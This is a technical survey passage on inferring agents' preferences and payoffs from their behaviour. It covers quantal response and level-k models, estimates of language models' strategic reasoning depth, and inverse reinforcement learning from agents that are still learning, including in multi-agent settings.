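*Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games* (Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2013) compares five models on ten pooled sets of experimental data, with 13,863 choices in 142 two-player games. It repeatedly fits each model to nine-tenths of the games and uses it to predict choices in the rest. The models are quantal response equilibrium, level-k, the Poisson cognitive hierarchy, noisy introspection (in which each further step of reasoning is noisier than the last) and quantal level-k, which Dale Stahl and Paul Wilson proposed in 1994. Quantal level-k players reason to level 0, 1 or 2 and respond noisily to what they expect. Those at level 2 can also be wrong about how noisy level-1 players are.

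Quantal level-k predicted best on the pooled data and on most of the separate datasets. Among the other models, those based on noise predicted better on some datasets and those based on limited depth of reasoning predicted better on others, which suggests that noise and depth are separate features of how people play. Nash equilibrium usually predicted worst, even with an allowance for random errors. In 82 percent of the games, some people took actions that are not part of any Nash equilibrium.

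Although quantal level-k predicted well, Wright and Leyton-Brown found that its best-fitting parameter values did not match their intended interpretations, and that a simpler model combining the Poisson hierarchy with noisy responses predicted better. They also estimated τ in the plain Poisson hierarchy to be between 0.51 and 0.59, far below the 1.5 its inventors had recommended. At τ = 0.55, 58 percent of people would be choosing at random. Players above level 0 never make errors in that model, so the 58 percent probably includes many people who do reason, but carelessly.

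*Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning* (2024), a newer and much larger study, analyses over 90,000 decisions in more than 2,400 games and finds systematic variation that the existing models miss.

### Estimating payoffs and depth together

Unlike these researchers, an analyst may not know the payoffs, and must then estimate them together with depth and noise. Let $n(a)$ be the number of times players took action *a*, let $\alpha_k$ be the share of players at level *k*, and let $\pi_k(a;\theta,\lambda)$ be the probability that a level-*k* player takes action *a* if the payoff parameters are θ. The analyst looks for the values that maximise

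$$\sum_a n(a)\,\log\sum_k \alpha_k\,\pi_k(a;\theta,\lambda).$$

Each level's behaviour follows from the behaviour of the levels below it, so the analyst can work upwards from level 0 without computing an equilibrium. But a change in depth of reasoning can affect behaviour in the same way as a change in payoffs.

Suppose two firms have the same unknown cost *c* per unit and the price is 100 minus their total output. A firm that expects its rival to produce *y* does best by producing (100 − *c* − *y*)/2. A level-0 firm produces 40. The analyst sees one firm produce 27.

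| Assumed reasoning | Output expected of rival | Inferred cost | Output if the price rises by 12 at every quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 40 | 6 | 33 |
| Level 2 | 14 | 32 | 30 |
| Level 3 | 31.3 | 14.7 | 31.5 |
| Equilibrium | 27 | 19 | 31 |

All four costs explain the observed output perfectly. If the firm is at level 1, its true cost is 6, but an analyst who assumes equilibrium will infer 19, and one who assumes level 2 will infer 32.

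A change in demand can settle the question, as the last column shows. A level-1 firm expands the most because it expects its rival to keep producing 40, while a level-2 firm holds back because it expects its rival to expand. An analyst with observations at two levels of demand can work out both the cost and the depth, provided neither changed in between.

The analyst also has to know what level-0 players do. If level-0 firms produce 45 instead of 40, the level-1 estimate of the cost falls from 6 to 1. *Models of Level-0 Behavior for Predicting Human Behavior in Games* (2016), also by Wright and Leyton-Brown, points out that the assumption about level 0 also affects predictions for strategic players, since they respond to the levels below them. Almost all earlier work had assumed that level-0 players choose each action with equal probability.

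When players have only a few actions, an analyst who assumes the wrong depth of reasoning can rule out the true payoff. Suppose that level-0 players in the Row and Column game mix evenly, and that Row always plays Up. A level-1 Row does this only if *v* is above 2, and a level-3 Row only if *v* is between 1 and 2. With *v* between 1 and 2, a level-1 Row would play Down, so a level-2 Column would play Left, and Up is the best reply to Left. If Row is at level 3, an analyst who assumes level 1 will wrongly conclude that *v* is above 2.

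### Biased planners acting alone

People acting alone can also depart systematically from the best plan. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) infers the preferences of agents who have false beliefs or whose plans are inconsistent over time. In one example, a diner can have lunch at a vegetarian café or at either of two branches of a doughnut shop. The diner ignores the nearer branch and heads for the café, but passes the second branch on the way and stops there for a doughnut.

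This makes little sense for a consistent planner, who would have gone to the nearer branch if they wanted a doughnut and kept walking if they preferred the café. Hyperbolic discounting, in which the value of a reward rises steeply as it gets close, can explain the behaviour. Suppose that the diner values the café meal at 15 and a doughnut at 6, and divides the value of anything *d* blocks away by 1 + *d*. At the start, the café is five blocks away and worth 15/6 = 2.5, while the nearer doughnut shop is two blocks away and worth 6/3 = 2, so the diner sets out for the café. At the door of the second branch, two blocks short of the café, the doughnut is worth 6 and the café meal only 15/3 = 5, so the diner goes in.

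This diner is naive because they don't foresee the temptation. A sophisticated diner with the same tastes would foresee it and take a route that avoids the second branch. Even if that makes the walk six blocks long, the café is worth 15/7 ≈ 2.1, which is still more than the nearer doughnut. An analyst who assumes consistent planning would see the detour as a waste of time, while one who allows for temptation would see it as evidence that the diner prefers the café and expects to give in if they pass the doughnuts.

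An agent's false beliefs can mislead an analyst in a similar way. If someone walks to a noodle shop, finds it closed and eats at the café, they probably wanted noodles. An analyst who assumes they knew it was closed would conclude that they wanted to eat at the café and took a strange route there.

To infer an agent's preferences, beliefs and biases together, the analyst lists possible combinations of them, simulates what an agent with each combination would do, and uses Bayes' rule to give more weight to combinations that predict the observed actions. The method can only find biases on the list. It also needs prior assumptions about which combinations are plausible, because the analyst cannot separate an agent's biases from its objectives using behaviour alone.

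Analysts can instead learn the bias from data, but the neural network that Shah and colleagues trained to do this lost more accuracy than it gained, even on simulated agents. Analysts with good reason to suspect a particular bias should therefore model it directly.

### Language models as players

UK AISI observes in its agenda that much alignment research treats bounded rationality as a limit on computation, and asks whether other models of bounded rationality would give different predictions. In at least one simple game, they do give different predictions for today's language models.

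Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, had six models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, play a game in which Row wins by matching Column's choice and Column wins by avoiding a match. As in the Row and Column game, Row should keep mixing evenly in equilibrium when one of its prizes rises. Yet when that prize was largest, all six models, playing as Row, chose the action with that prize at least 95 percent of the time. In an earlier experiment, 96 percent of people did the same. A level-1 player would too, because that action is the best reply to an opponent who mixes evenly. At the smallest prize, where a level-1 Row would be indifferent, the models nearly always chose whichever action the prompt listed first. Quantal response also predicts a shift towards the larger prize, so the shift alone does not show that the models are level-1 players.

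Liu, Du and colleagues (2025) estimated depth directly in *CHBench*, fitting two models of limited depth, level-k and the Poisson hierarchy, to six language models of the GPT-4o generation in 15 games. Average depths ranged from about 0.7 to 1.1 under level-k and from 0.4 to 1.2 under the Poisson hierarchy. The language models' ranking depended on which of the two was used, with Llama 3.1 70B first under level-k but third under the Poisson hierarchy.

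*Large Language Model Strategic Reasoning Evaluation through Behavioral Game Theory* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) estimates the reasoning depth of 22 language models separately in each of 13 games, using a model that combines Poisson depths with noisy responses. OpenAI's o1 had a depth of 4.7 in one competitive game but 0.07 in a game that mixed cooperation and conflict. That difference may have more to do with payoffs than with reasoning. In a prisoner's dilemma, for example, anyone who cares only about their own payoff will defect after a single step of reasoning, so a language model that cooperates because it values the other player's payoff will get a depth near zero, however deeply it reasons.

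The same confusion can affect estimates of λ. Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, found that language models cooperated about 90 percent of the time in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, but the models' estimated λ was almost exactly zero, the value for random choice. The payoff formula used to estimate λ favours defection in most rounds, so steady cooperation looks like a failure to respond to payoffs.

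In a bluffing game, Pechon-Elkins and Chun estimated λ at between 0.53 and 1.11 for five models, but they used payoffs that differed from those in the game. A fixed bluffing rate for each model predicted new choices at least as well as quantal response did. Two rewordings of the rules raised GPT-4o-mini's bluffing rate from 8 percent to 65 percent or more, but left Claude Haiku 4.5's close to 59 percent.

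Some of the randomness in a language model's choices comes from a setting called temperature. *Decision Aggregation under Quantal Response* (2026) reports that raising it from 0.5 to 1 lowered one model's λ from 13.25 to 8.93 in a task with a single decision-maker. An analyst who compares λ across AI systems should therefore check that the systems were run at the same temperature.

Noisy-choice models fit people much better than they fit language models. Zhao, Jain and Subramanian (2026), in *Correlated Quantal Response Equilibrium*, collected 201,600 choices from six OpenAI models in the twelve games that Selten and Chmura had used with people. They fitted a logit equilibrium separately to each game and pair of players. The average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the fitted and observed distributions was 0.24 when language models played each other and 0.009 when people did. Allowing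 the players' actions to be correlated reduced the divergence for language models only to 0.235.

Even when people and language models reason to the same depth, they may learn differently. In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) studied 411 people and four language models playing 300-round games of rock-paper-scissors against simple bots. They used an automated search to find short programs that predict each player's moves. Every program they selected was level 1, meaning it forecast the bot's next move but did not model the bot as a forecaster too. But the program for people tracked only how often the bot had made each move, while the one for Gemini 2.5 Pro tracked which move tended to follow which. Even after Wang and colleagues refitted its parameters, the program for people predicted language models less well than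 the models' own programs did, and the reverse was also true.

A language model with a low estimated depth may still be able to reason further. Zhang and Sarkar told four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek v4 Pro, how deeply their opponent reasoned, from level 0 to level 9. In every game, each model's reply was within one level of the correct depth in at least 80 percent of trials. When the models had to infer the opponent's depth from 30 past actions, they chose the correct action in 80 to 90 percent of trials in one game and under 3 percent in another. Depths near 1 in other experiments may therefore partly reflect how deeply language models expect their opponents to reason, although those experiments used different models.

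For inferring objectives, it matters most whether a depth or λ estimated in one game predicts choices in another. Wright and Leyton-Brown tested this for people, but the evidence on language models does not establish it. Liu and colleagues found that each model's strategy was fairly stable against different opponents, but only within the same game. Wang and colleagues predicted new matches, but only of rock-paper-scissors, and Zhao and colleagues measured fit on the data they had used for fitting. The variation in Jia and colleagues' estimates for o1 suggests that depth may not carry over well between games. An analyst who wants to infer a language model's objective in a new game should first measure its depth in a similar game where its objective is known.

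## Using the learning process as evidence

At best, the methods described so far still work when agents are learning, but they do not use the learning as evidence. Regret-based inference, for example, compares total payoffs over a record, so shuffling the rounds would not change its estimate. But the order of the rounds is also informative. If an agent is moving towards an action, that action has probably been yielding higher payoffs than the alternatives, and the speed of the move can indicate how much higher.

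### Payoffs from the speed of learning

Exponential weights, also known as multiplicative weights, is the simplest rule to invert. After each round the agent multiplies the probability of every action *a* by $e^{\eta u(a)}$, where *u*(*a*) is what the action would have earned and η is the learning rate, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. The rescaling cancels when we compare two actions, so

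$$\log\frac{p_{t+1}(a)}{p_{t+1}(b)}=\log\frac{p_t(a)}{p_t(b)}+\eta\,\big[u_t(a)-u_t(b)\big].$$

Suppose an agent moves from 50:50 to 52.5:47.5 in one round. The log-ratio rises from 0 to 0.1, so if η = 0.1, the payoff gap was about 1.

Using the learning process corrects the error in the Row and Column example. When Column played Left 80 percent of the time and Row split evenly, every method that used only the even split gave *v* = 1.25 instead of 2. But suppose Row uses exponential weights with η = 0.1 and responds to Column's strategy. Up earns 0.8 × 2 − 1 = 0.6 more than Down, so in one update Row's log-odds of Up rise by 0.06 and its probability of Up rises from 50 to 51.5 percent. From this shift, the analyst solves 0.1(0.8*v* − 1) = 0.06 and gets *v* = 2.

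If η is unknown, a single step reveals only the product of η and the gap, and several steps reveal only the ratios of gaps. Those ratios can be enough when one payoff is known. Suppose Column later plays Left 60 percent of the time and Row's log-odds then rise by 0.02 a round. The gap has shrunk to a third of its earlier size, so 0.8*v* − 1 = 3(0.6*v* − 1), which again gives *v* = 2. As with quantal response, this relies on knowing that Down pays 1 and on seeing Row at two values of Column's frequency, but here that frequency changes because the players are learning.

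The analyst can estimate *v* from the players' moves without seeing Row's probabilities. If Row updates on Column's actual moves, then after *T* rounds in which Column played Left *L* times, Row's log-odds of Up are a constant plus η*vL* − η*T*. A logistic regression of Row's actions on *L* and *T* estimates η*v* and η, and dividing the first by the second gives an estimate of *v*.

The calculation is reliable only if the assumed learning rule is correct. Many learners reduce their learning rate over time. If Row's η had halved between the two observations, the later step would have been 0.01 instead of 0.02, and an analyst who assumed a constant η would have inferred *v* ≈ 1.79.

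### Learners who see only their own rewards

To use exponential weights, an agent must know what every action would have earned. But someone choosing between restaurants learns only about the one they visit. The standard model of this situation is the multi-armed bandit, in which an agent repeatedly picks one of several options with unknown average rewards and sees only the reward of the option it picked. The agent must therefore explore, which means trying options that look worse in case they are better.

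When Russell posed the problem of IRL in 1998, he asked whether one could determine a reward function "by observation during, rather than after, learning". *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator* (Guo, Agrawal et al., 2021) answers this question for bandits. An agent that has finished learning always picks the best option, so its choices provide no information about how bad the others are. While an agent is still exploring, the timing of its choices can provide this information. One popular algorithm, UCB, always picks the option with the highest score, which is the option's average reward so far plus a bonus of $\sqrt{2(\log T)/n}$, where *n* is the number of times the algorithm has tried the option and *T* is the planned number of rounds. When it switches between two options, their scores must be nearly equal. Suppose *T* = 10,000 and the algorithm returns to an option it has tried 100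 times after trying another 9,000 times. The bonuses are 0.43 and 0.05, so the averages must differ by about 0.38.

The learner's own average for the rarer option comes from only 100 samples, which limits how accurately any analyst can estimate that option's reward. With rewards between 0 and 1, Guo and colleagues prove that for an option the learner tries *n* times on average, no method can guarantee an expected error below $1/(16\sqrt{n})$. Efficient learners try bad options only about log *T* times in *T* rounds, so going from a thousand rounds to a million lowers this bound by just 30 percent. Rewards are easier to infer from learners that explore more, and so have more regret.

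Knowing that an agent is a no-regret learner is not enough to estimate rewards. Guo and colleagues give the example of an agent that picks options at random for about $T^{2/3}$ rounds and then commits to whichever did best. Its average regret shrinks to zero in every bandit problem, but its behaviour looks the same whether the best option is slightly or far better than the others.

Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026), in *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, aim for the learner's beliefs about the rewards instead of the rewards themselves. They consider learners that pick option *a* with probability $F((\mu_a-\kappa)/\sigma_a)$. Here $\mu_a$ is the average reward the learner expects, $\sigma_a$ is its uncertainty, *F* is a known increasing function, and κ makes the probabilities sum to one. The uncertainty depends only on which options the learner has tried, given its initial uncertainty and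 the noise in the rewards, so an analyst who knows those two things can compute it. Inverting *F* then gives the believed gap between two options:

$$\mu_a-\mu_b=\sigma_a F^{-1}(p_a)-\sigma_b F^{-1}(p_b).$$

The inversion becomes unstable as the learner settles on one option. Suppose that *F* is the normal distribution function and both uncertainties are 0.1. If the learner's choice probabilities are 70 and 30 percent, the believed gap is 0.105, and misjudging the probabilities by one percentage point changes it by only 0.006. If they are 98.5 and 1.5 percent, the gap is 0.43, and misjudging them as 99.5 and 0.5 percent changes it by 0.08. Petriconi and colleagues therefore use only rounds in which the learner still gives both options a reasonable probability. Even a perfect inversion would recover the learner's mistaken beliefs along with its correct ones. Those beliefs are suitable for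 predicting its next choice, but not for deciding what is good for it.

### Rewards from successive policies

In a task with many steps, an action affects both the immediate reward and the situations the agent will face later. An analyst who wants the reward function has to separate the two. Jacq, Geist and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from a Learner*, do this by comparing two successive policies, π₁ and π₂. They assume that the learner works out the value $Q_1(s,a)$ of taking action *a* in state *s* and following π₁ from then on, and then switches to

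$$\pi_2(a\mid s)\;\propto\;e^{Q_1(s,a)/\tau}.$$

The temperature τ sets how much the learner randomises, and the value includes a bonus for randomness in later choices. Taking logarithms, τ log π₂(*a*|*s*) equals $Q_1(s,a)$ apart from a term that is the same for every action in the state. Since $Q_1$ is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the future, subtracting the future part leaves an estimate of the reward:

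$$\hat r(s,a)=\tau\log\pi_2(a\mid s)+\tau\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_1(\cdot\mid s')\,\big\|\,\pi_2(\cdot\mid s')\big)\Big].$$

Here γ is the discount factor, *s*′ is the next state, and KL measures how much the two policies differ at *s*′. The estimate differs from the true reward only by a shaping term, *f*(*s*) − γ𝔼[*f*(*s*′)] for some function *f*. Over a whole run these terms cancel except for *f* at the starting state, so they do not affect which policy is best. But they depend on how actions lead to new states, so the estimate may be misleading if the environment changes.

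In a small grid world where Jacq and colleagues knew both policies exactly, observing one improvement was enough to infer a reward that trained an agent to the highest possible score, 5.68. The learner itself scored −19.7 with its first policy and 0.72 with its second. The researchers then tested the method with only 1,000 sampled actions per policy, a temperature of 0.7 instead of the true 0.3, and learners that mostly did not follow the assumed rule.

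| How the learner improved | Learner's best score | Score of an agent trained on the inferred reward |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed rule | 4.18 | 4.68 |
| Soft value iteration | 3.59 | 4.73 |
| Q-learning | 3.99 | 3.65 |
| Random steps towards the best policy | 1.76 | 3.95 |

Assuming the wrong temperature does little harm, because τ multiplies both terms of the formula and so changes only the scale of the estimate. A wrong discount factor or a wrong model of the environment would distort the estimated rewards relative to each other. The assumption that the learner switches fully to its improved policy also matters. The agent with a payoff gap of 1 that uses exponential weights moves from 50:50 to 52.5:47.5 and then to 55:45. The formula gives a gap of 0.1τ after the first step and 0.2τ after the second, though the payoffs never changed. Such a trend is a reason to suspect that the assumed learning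 rule is wrong.

On simulated robots, agents trained on the inferred reward did better than the learner's last observed policy in three of four tasks. In the fourth, a one-legged hopper, they did worse than the learner's first observed policy. Jacq and colleagues suspect that the robot fell over so often early in training that the method wrongly inferred that lying on the ground was a goal.

*Multi-Agent Learning from Learners* (Caliskan, Chini and Maghsudi, 2023) extends the formula to several agents who learn at once, without assuming equilibrium. If the others keep their policies fixed while an agent evaluates its own, they are part of its environment. The analyst then recovers each agent's reward averaged over the others' actions, up to shaping. When all the agents update together, an agent may end up worse off, but the inference still works because it depends only on how the agents update.

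### Least squares on a learner's steps

Many learning algorithms change a policy gradually by adjusting a list of parameters *x*, such as the weights of a neural network, in the direction that raises the expected total reward fastest. Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli (2020), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner*, infer rewards from these adjustments. Let the reward be a weighted sum of known features with unknown weights θ, and let ψ(*x*) list the expected discounted total of each feature under the policy. The expected total reward is then θ·ψ(*x*). If $G_t$ is the matrix of derivatives of ψ with respect to the parameters at step *t*, the learner's step is

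$$d_t = x_{t+1}-x_t=\eta_t\,G_t\,\theta.$$

This is linear in θ. The analyst chooses the weights that minimise $\sum_t\lVert d_t-\eta_tG_t\theta\rVert^2$. Setting the derivative to zero gives $\sum_t\eta_tG_t^\top(d_t-\eta_tG_t\theta)=0$, and solving for θ gives

$$\hat\theta=\Big(\sum_t\eta_t^2\,G_t^\top G_t\Big)^{-1}\sum_t\eta_t\,G_t^\top d_t.$$

The inverse exists only if the steps depend on every combination of the weights. Suppose that Row's only parameter is its probability of playing Up, that both *v* and Down's payoff *d* are unknown, and that η = 0.1. When Column plays Left with probability *q*, Row's step is 0.1(*qv* − *d*). One step gives one equation for two unknowns, so the matrix has no inverse. If Row's probability of Up rises by 0.06 when *q* = 0.8 and by 0.02 when *q* = 0.6, the two equations give *v* = 2 and *d* = 1. An analyst who thought η was 0.2 would instead get *v*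 = 1 and *d* = 0.5. Once a learner reaches its best policy, the policy stops changing, so there are no further steps to fit.

In practice the analyst sees the agent's actions, not its parameters. Ramponi and colleagues first find the parameters that make the actions at each stage most likely, then alternate between estimating the learning rates and the weights. Doubling every learning rate and halving every weight leaves the steps unchanged, so this version cannot recover the scale of the rewards. If each step has its own free learning rate, only the direction of the step is informative. Row has a single parameter, so the direction would show only whether Up gave a higher reward than Down.

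In a grid world, Ramponi and colleagues' method recovered the reward weights from four kinds of learner, including Q-learning, which does not follow this gradient. Jacq and colleagues' method failed on the gradient learner and needed more steps for two of the others. Ramponi and colleagues' method also found a useful reward for the hopping robot, but it had the advantage of well-chosen features (the hopper's reward depended only on distance moved and effort used), whereas Jacq and colleagues had to fit a neural network.

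Sivakumar, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents*, use a neural network for the reward too, so they don't have to choose features. Their method needs only the learner's trajectories (its sequences of states and actions) and a known, small learning rate. A single trajectory is too short to reveal a policy, so they group consecutive trajectories into bundles and fit one policy to each bundle. A larger bundle contains more data but mixes policies that differ more. They look for rewards that explain how the fitted policy parameters change from one bundle to the next.

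They tested this on a learner crossing a seven-by-seven grid, with 5,000 trajectories in bundles of 15. A policy trained on the inferred rewards earned 57.8 on average, compared with 57.5 for the learner. The method assumes that the learner uses a particular gradient rule, and the analyst must guess the structure of the learner's network. Guessing 8 or 24 hidden units instead of the true 16 did no harm, but guessing 32 reduced the average to 46.9. If the analyst had the learning rate wrong by a constant factor, the inferred rewards would be wrong by the inverse factor. If the rate fell during training and the analyst assumed it was constant, the analyst would underestimate the rewards that drove the later steps.

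The theoretical guarantee for the bundles is of little use for this experiment. It bounds the error in a fitted policy by a sum that includes 4γ(*B* − 1)ε/(1 − γ), where *B* is the bundle size and ε is the most that the policy changes between trajectories. With the experiment's bundle size of 15 and discount factor of 0.999, this term is about 56,000ε. The error cannot exceed 1 anyway, so the bound is informative only if ε is less than about 1/56,000.

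### Helping someone who is still learning

A machine that assists people may have to infer what they want before they know it themselves. In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) study a person and a robot working together on a bandit problem. In each round, the person suggests an option and the robot decides which option to take. The person then sees the reward, while the robot sees only the suggestions.

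If the person already knows the rewards and errs at random, the robot can choose the option the person has suggested most often. This strategy can fail permanently if the person is still learning the rewards. Suppose a person is choosing between a familiar option and a better new one, and always suggests whichever has done better so far. After a few unlucky results with the new option, they will stop suggesting it. The robot then takes their suggestions as evidence that they prefer the familiar option and keeps choosing it, so neither of them learns more about the new one.

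Chan and colleagues measured the effect of ignoring a person's learning in simulations with four options and 50 rounds, where each reward was 0 or 1. One simulated person usually suggested the option with the best average so far and occasionally a random one. A robot trained to help this kind of learner raised the total reward by 2.13, while a robot that assumed the person already knew the rewards lowered it by 3.95. Ignoring learning also made inference worse: for three of the five kinds of learner, an analyst who did so had a less accurate idea of the rewards after observing five actions than before observing any.

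Learners who do well on their own are not always the easiest to help. A learner that repeats an option after a reward of 1 and switches after a 0 never settles on the best option, so its average regret never shrinks to zero. But a robot can infer the last reward exactly from each option the learner suggests. With the robot's help, this learner's total regret was 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best unassisted learner. Across twelve learners, those whose first five actions revealed more about the best option had less regret when assisted. All the learners were simple algorithms, so the figures may not apply to real people.

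### What a learner's choices reveal in general

The methods above each assume a particular learning rule. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) examines what an analyst can infer from much weaker assumptions. A learner acts for *T* steps and sees its rewards, which come from a fixed reward function *R*\*. The analyst sees only the states and actions, and gives a new estimate $R_t$ of *R*\* after each step. The paper covers both tasks with a single state, where the learner chooses repeatedly from the same set of actions, and tasks with many states.

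The learner can be modelled in two ways. A no-regret learner has total regret of at most *f*(*T*) over *T* steps, where *f*(*T*)/*T* shrinks to zero. A Boltzmann learner has its own reward estimates $\hat R_t$ and chooses action *a* with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda\hat R_t(a)}$, as in logit quantal response. Its estimates improve enough that their total error over *T* steps also grows more slowly than *T*. However, λ stays fixed, so a Boltzmann learner keeps making mistakes even when it knows the rewards perfectly.

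Abdel Sadek and colleagues measure the analyst's error in three ways. The first, best-response distance, is the reward lost by always taking the action that looks best under the analyst's current estimate. The second is the KL divergence between the choice probabilities that the estimated and true rewards imply for a Boltzmann agent. The third and strictest is the largest error in the estimated reward of any action. They add up each error over all *T* steps and count a method as successful if the total grows more slowly than *T*, so that the average error approaches zero. The results are the same for one state and for many.

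| Learner | Best response | Choice probabilities | Every reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-regret | Possible | Impossible | Impossible |
| Boltzmann | Conjectured | Conjectured | Possible |

The analyst can find good actions by copying a no-regret learner. After each step, the analyst assigns a reward of 1 to the action the learner has just taken and 0 to all others. The best response to this estimate is to repeat that action, so the analyst loses in each round what the learner lost in the round before. With rewards between 0 and 1, the analyst loses at most 1 on the first guess and at most 1 + *f*(*T*) in total. If the learner's total regret after 10,000 rounds is 100, the analyst loses at most 101, or about 0.01 a round. With many states, the analyst copies the learner's last action in each state, and the bound becomes the number of states plus *f*(*T*).

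This is imitation, and the "reward function" it produces is of little use for anything else. An analyst studying Row and Column could not use it to determine whether Row would still play Up if the payoff for Down were 1.5 instead of 1.

No method can do much better from the no-regret assumption alone. Suppose there are two actions and the learner always takes the first. It has no regret whether the rewards are (1, 0) or (½, ½). The behaviour is identical, so the analyst must give the same estimates in both cases. The second action's reward is 0 in one case and ½ in the other, so any estimate is off by at least ¼ in one of them. Over *T* rounds, the total error in that case is at least *T*/4. The two cases also imply different choice probabilities, so no method can succeed on that measure either.

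This learner may be unrealistic, because an agent that did not know the rewards would have to try the second action at least once. The agent from Guo and colleagues that explores at random and then commits is a similar example without this weakness. It has to discover the best action, and its regret vanishes whatever the rewards are, yet its behaviour hardly depends on how much worse the other actions are.

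Boltzmann learners are more informative because they keep taking every action, and take better ones more often. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use an averaging strategy. Let $p_t(a)$ be the share of past rounds in which the learner took action *a*, and let $|\mathcal{A}|$ be the number of actions. Apart from a constant that fixes the sum of the rewards, the estimate is

$$R_t(a)=\frac1\lambda\Big(\log p_t(a)-\frac{1}{|\mathcal A|}\sum_{a'}\log p_t(a')\Big).$$

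This method applies the ordinary logit inversion to the whole record. It does not use the order of the actions, and it relies on the learner's early mistakes making up a shrinking share of the data. The analyst's error comes from chance variation in the learner's choices and from the learner's past errors about the rewards. If the learner's total error grows like √*T*, both parts of the analyst's total error do too, apart from a logarithmic factor in the first, so the analyst's average error shrinks roughly like 1/√*T*.

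The guarantee holds only once the learner has taken every action, and the bound is inversely proportional to the probability of the least likely action. With λ = 5 and two actions whose rewards differ by 1, the learner takes the worse action 0.7 percent of the time, which multiplies the bound by about 150. The analyst also has to know λ because, as with quantal response, a wrong value rescales every estimated difference in rewards.

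For Boltzmann learners, Abdel Sadek and colleagues conjecture that some method keeps the total error in choice probabilities below a constant times $\lambda\sqrt{|\mathcal A|T}$ when there is one state, with a similar bound for many states. They show that such a method would also find good actions. In the one-state case, the averaging strategy already gives a weaker guarantee. If no estimated reward is off by more than *e*, the action that looks best loses at most 2*e* and the logarithm of each choice probability is off by at most 2λ*e*, so the errors in choice probabilities also vanish on average. Proving the conjecture would mainly show that these errors can vanish faster, without the penalty for rare actions. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also leave open what happens when rewards are random.

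### Identifying the learning rule

An analyst who assumes the wrong learning rule can mistake a change in the learner's speed for a change in its payoffs. Suppose Up keeps earning 0.6 more than Down while Row uses exponential weights with η = 0.1. Row's probability of playing Up rises by about 0.015 a round when it is 0.5, but only about 0.005 when it is 0.9. An analyst who assumes that equal payoff gaps always produce equal steps in probability will conclude that the advantage of Up has fallen by almost two thirds.

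Sakos, Varvitsiotis and Piliouras (2023), in *Data-Scarce Identification of Game Dynamics via Sum-of-Squares Optimization*, study the opposite problem, where the payoffs are known and the learning rule is not. They observe the players' mixed strategies, and how fast these change, at about five moments in one short stretch of play. They look for polynomials that give the speed of change at every combination of strategies.

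Five observations alone are far too few to identify a learning rule. Even Row's rate of change under exponential weights, given earlier as *x*(1 − *x*)(2*y* − 1), is a cubic polynomial, and a general cubic in two variables has ten coefficients. Sakos and colleagues make up for the missing data with conditions that any sensible rule should meet. These include keeping probabilities between 0 and 1 and having players with interchangeable roles adjust in the same way. The researchers can also require players to move towards actions with higher payoffs, or to respond to the others only through their own payoffs. Sum-of-squares programming, an optimisation method, enforces such conditions at every combination of strategies, including those the players never reached.

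In simulations, the method recovered the learning rules almost perfectly, even in a version of rock-paper-scissors where play is chaotic. In congestion games with up to hundreds of players, it also predicted which equilibrium they would reach. An analyst could use it to identify agents' learning rule in a game with known payoffs, then use that rule to infer their payoffs in another game. This would work only if the agents learn the same way in both games, which Sakos and colleagues did not test.

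## Several agents acting over time

The standard model of several agents acting over many steps is a Markov game, which has a set of states. In each state *s* every agent chooses an action, and the joint action *a* gives agent *i* a reward $r_i(s,a)$ and moves the game to state *s*′ with probability $P(s'\mid s,a)$. Agent *i*'s policy $\pi_i$ gives its action probabilities in each state. The agent wants to maximise its value,

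$$V_i^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_i(s_t,a_t)\,\Big|\,s_0=s\Big].$$

In a Nash equilibrium, no agent can raise its value in any state by changing only its own policy. A normal-form game is a Markov game with one state and one step.

When the other agents' policies are fixed, each agent faces a single-agent task. Fu, Tacchetti and colleagues (2021) use this in *Evaluating Strategic Structures in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* to avoid computing equilibria. They run single-agent IRL once for each agent, holding the others to their observed policies, and prove that the observed policies are an approximate equilibrium under the inferred rewards.

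Rewards inferred this way may stop predicting an agent's behaviour once the other agents change their behaviour. Suppose a delivery van takes an 18-minute road instead of a bridge, which takes 10 minutes when clear and 30 when another van is on it. If the other van is there half the time, the bridge takes 20 minutes on average, so the road is the faster choice. An analyst who concludes that the driver dislikes bridges will predict the wrong route once the other van is gone.

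### How the solution concept changes the inference

Lin, Adams and Beling (2018) point out in *Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Certain General-Sum Stochastic Games* that the analyst must know the solution concept in advance, because the agents' actions do not reveal it. Each concept places different conditions on the rewards. In the table, an agent's payoff includes the discounted value of what happens later.

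| Assumed play | Condition in every state |
|---|---|
| Cooperative | No other joint action has a higher total payoff |
| Nash | No agent gains by changing only its own action |
| Correlated | No agent, told its own action, gains by playing another |
| Zero-sum | The Nash condition, with rewards that always sum to zero |

Suppose a warehouse robot stops to let another pass. If the robots were cooperating, stopping raised their total payoff, though it may have lowered the payoff of the robot that stopped. Under Nash play, stopping must have been best for the first robot, perhaps because it avoided a collision. In a zero-sum game, stopping must also have left the second robot with the lowest payoff the first could impose. Under correlated play, the first robot may have stopped and the second gone in response to a signal.

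Lin and colleagues tested their methods on two agents finding their way home across a small grid, with rewards between 0 and 1. When the agents played the Nash equilibrium with the highest total payoff, the method designed for that case recovered the rewards exactly. Single-agent IRL had an error of 0.271, and an older multi-agent method 0.104. The older method also assumed a Nash equilibrium, so its error must come from how it chose among the many rewards that fit, not from a wrong solution concept.

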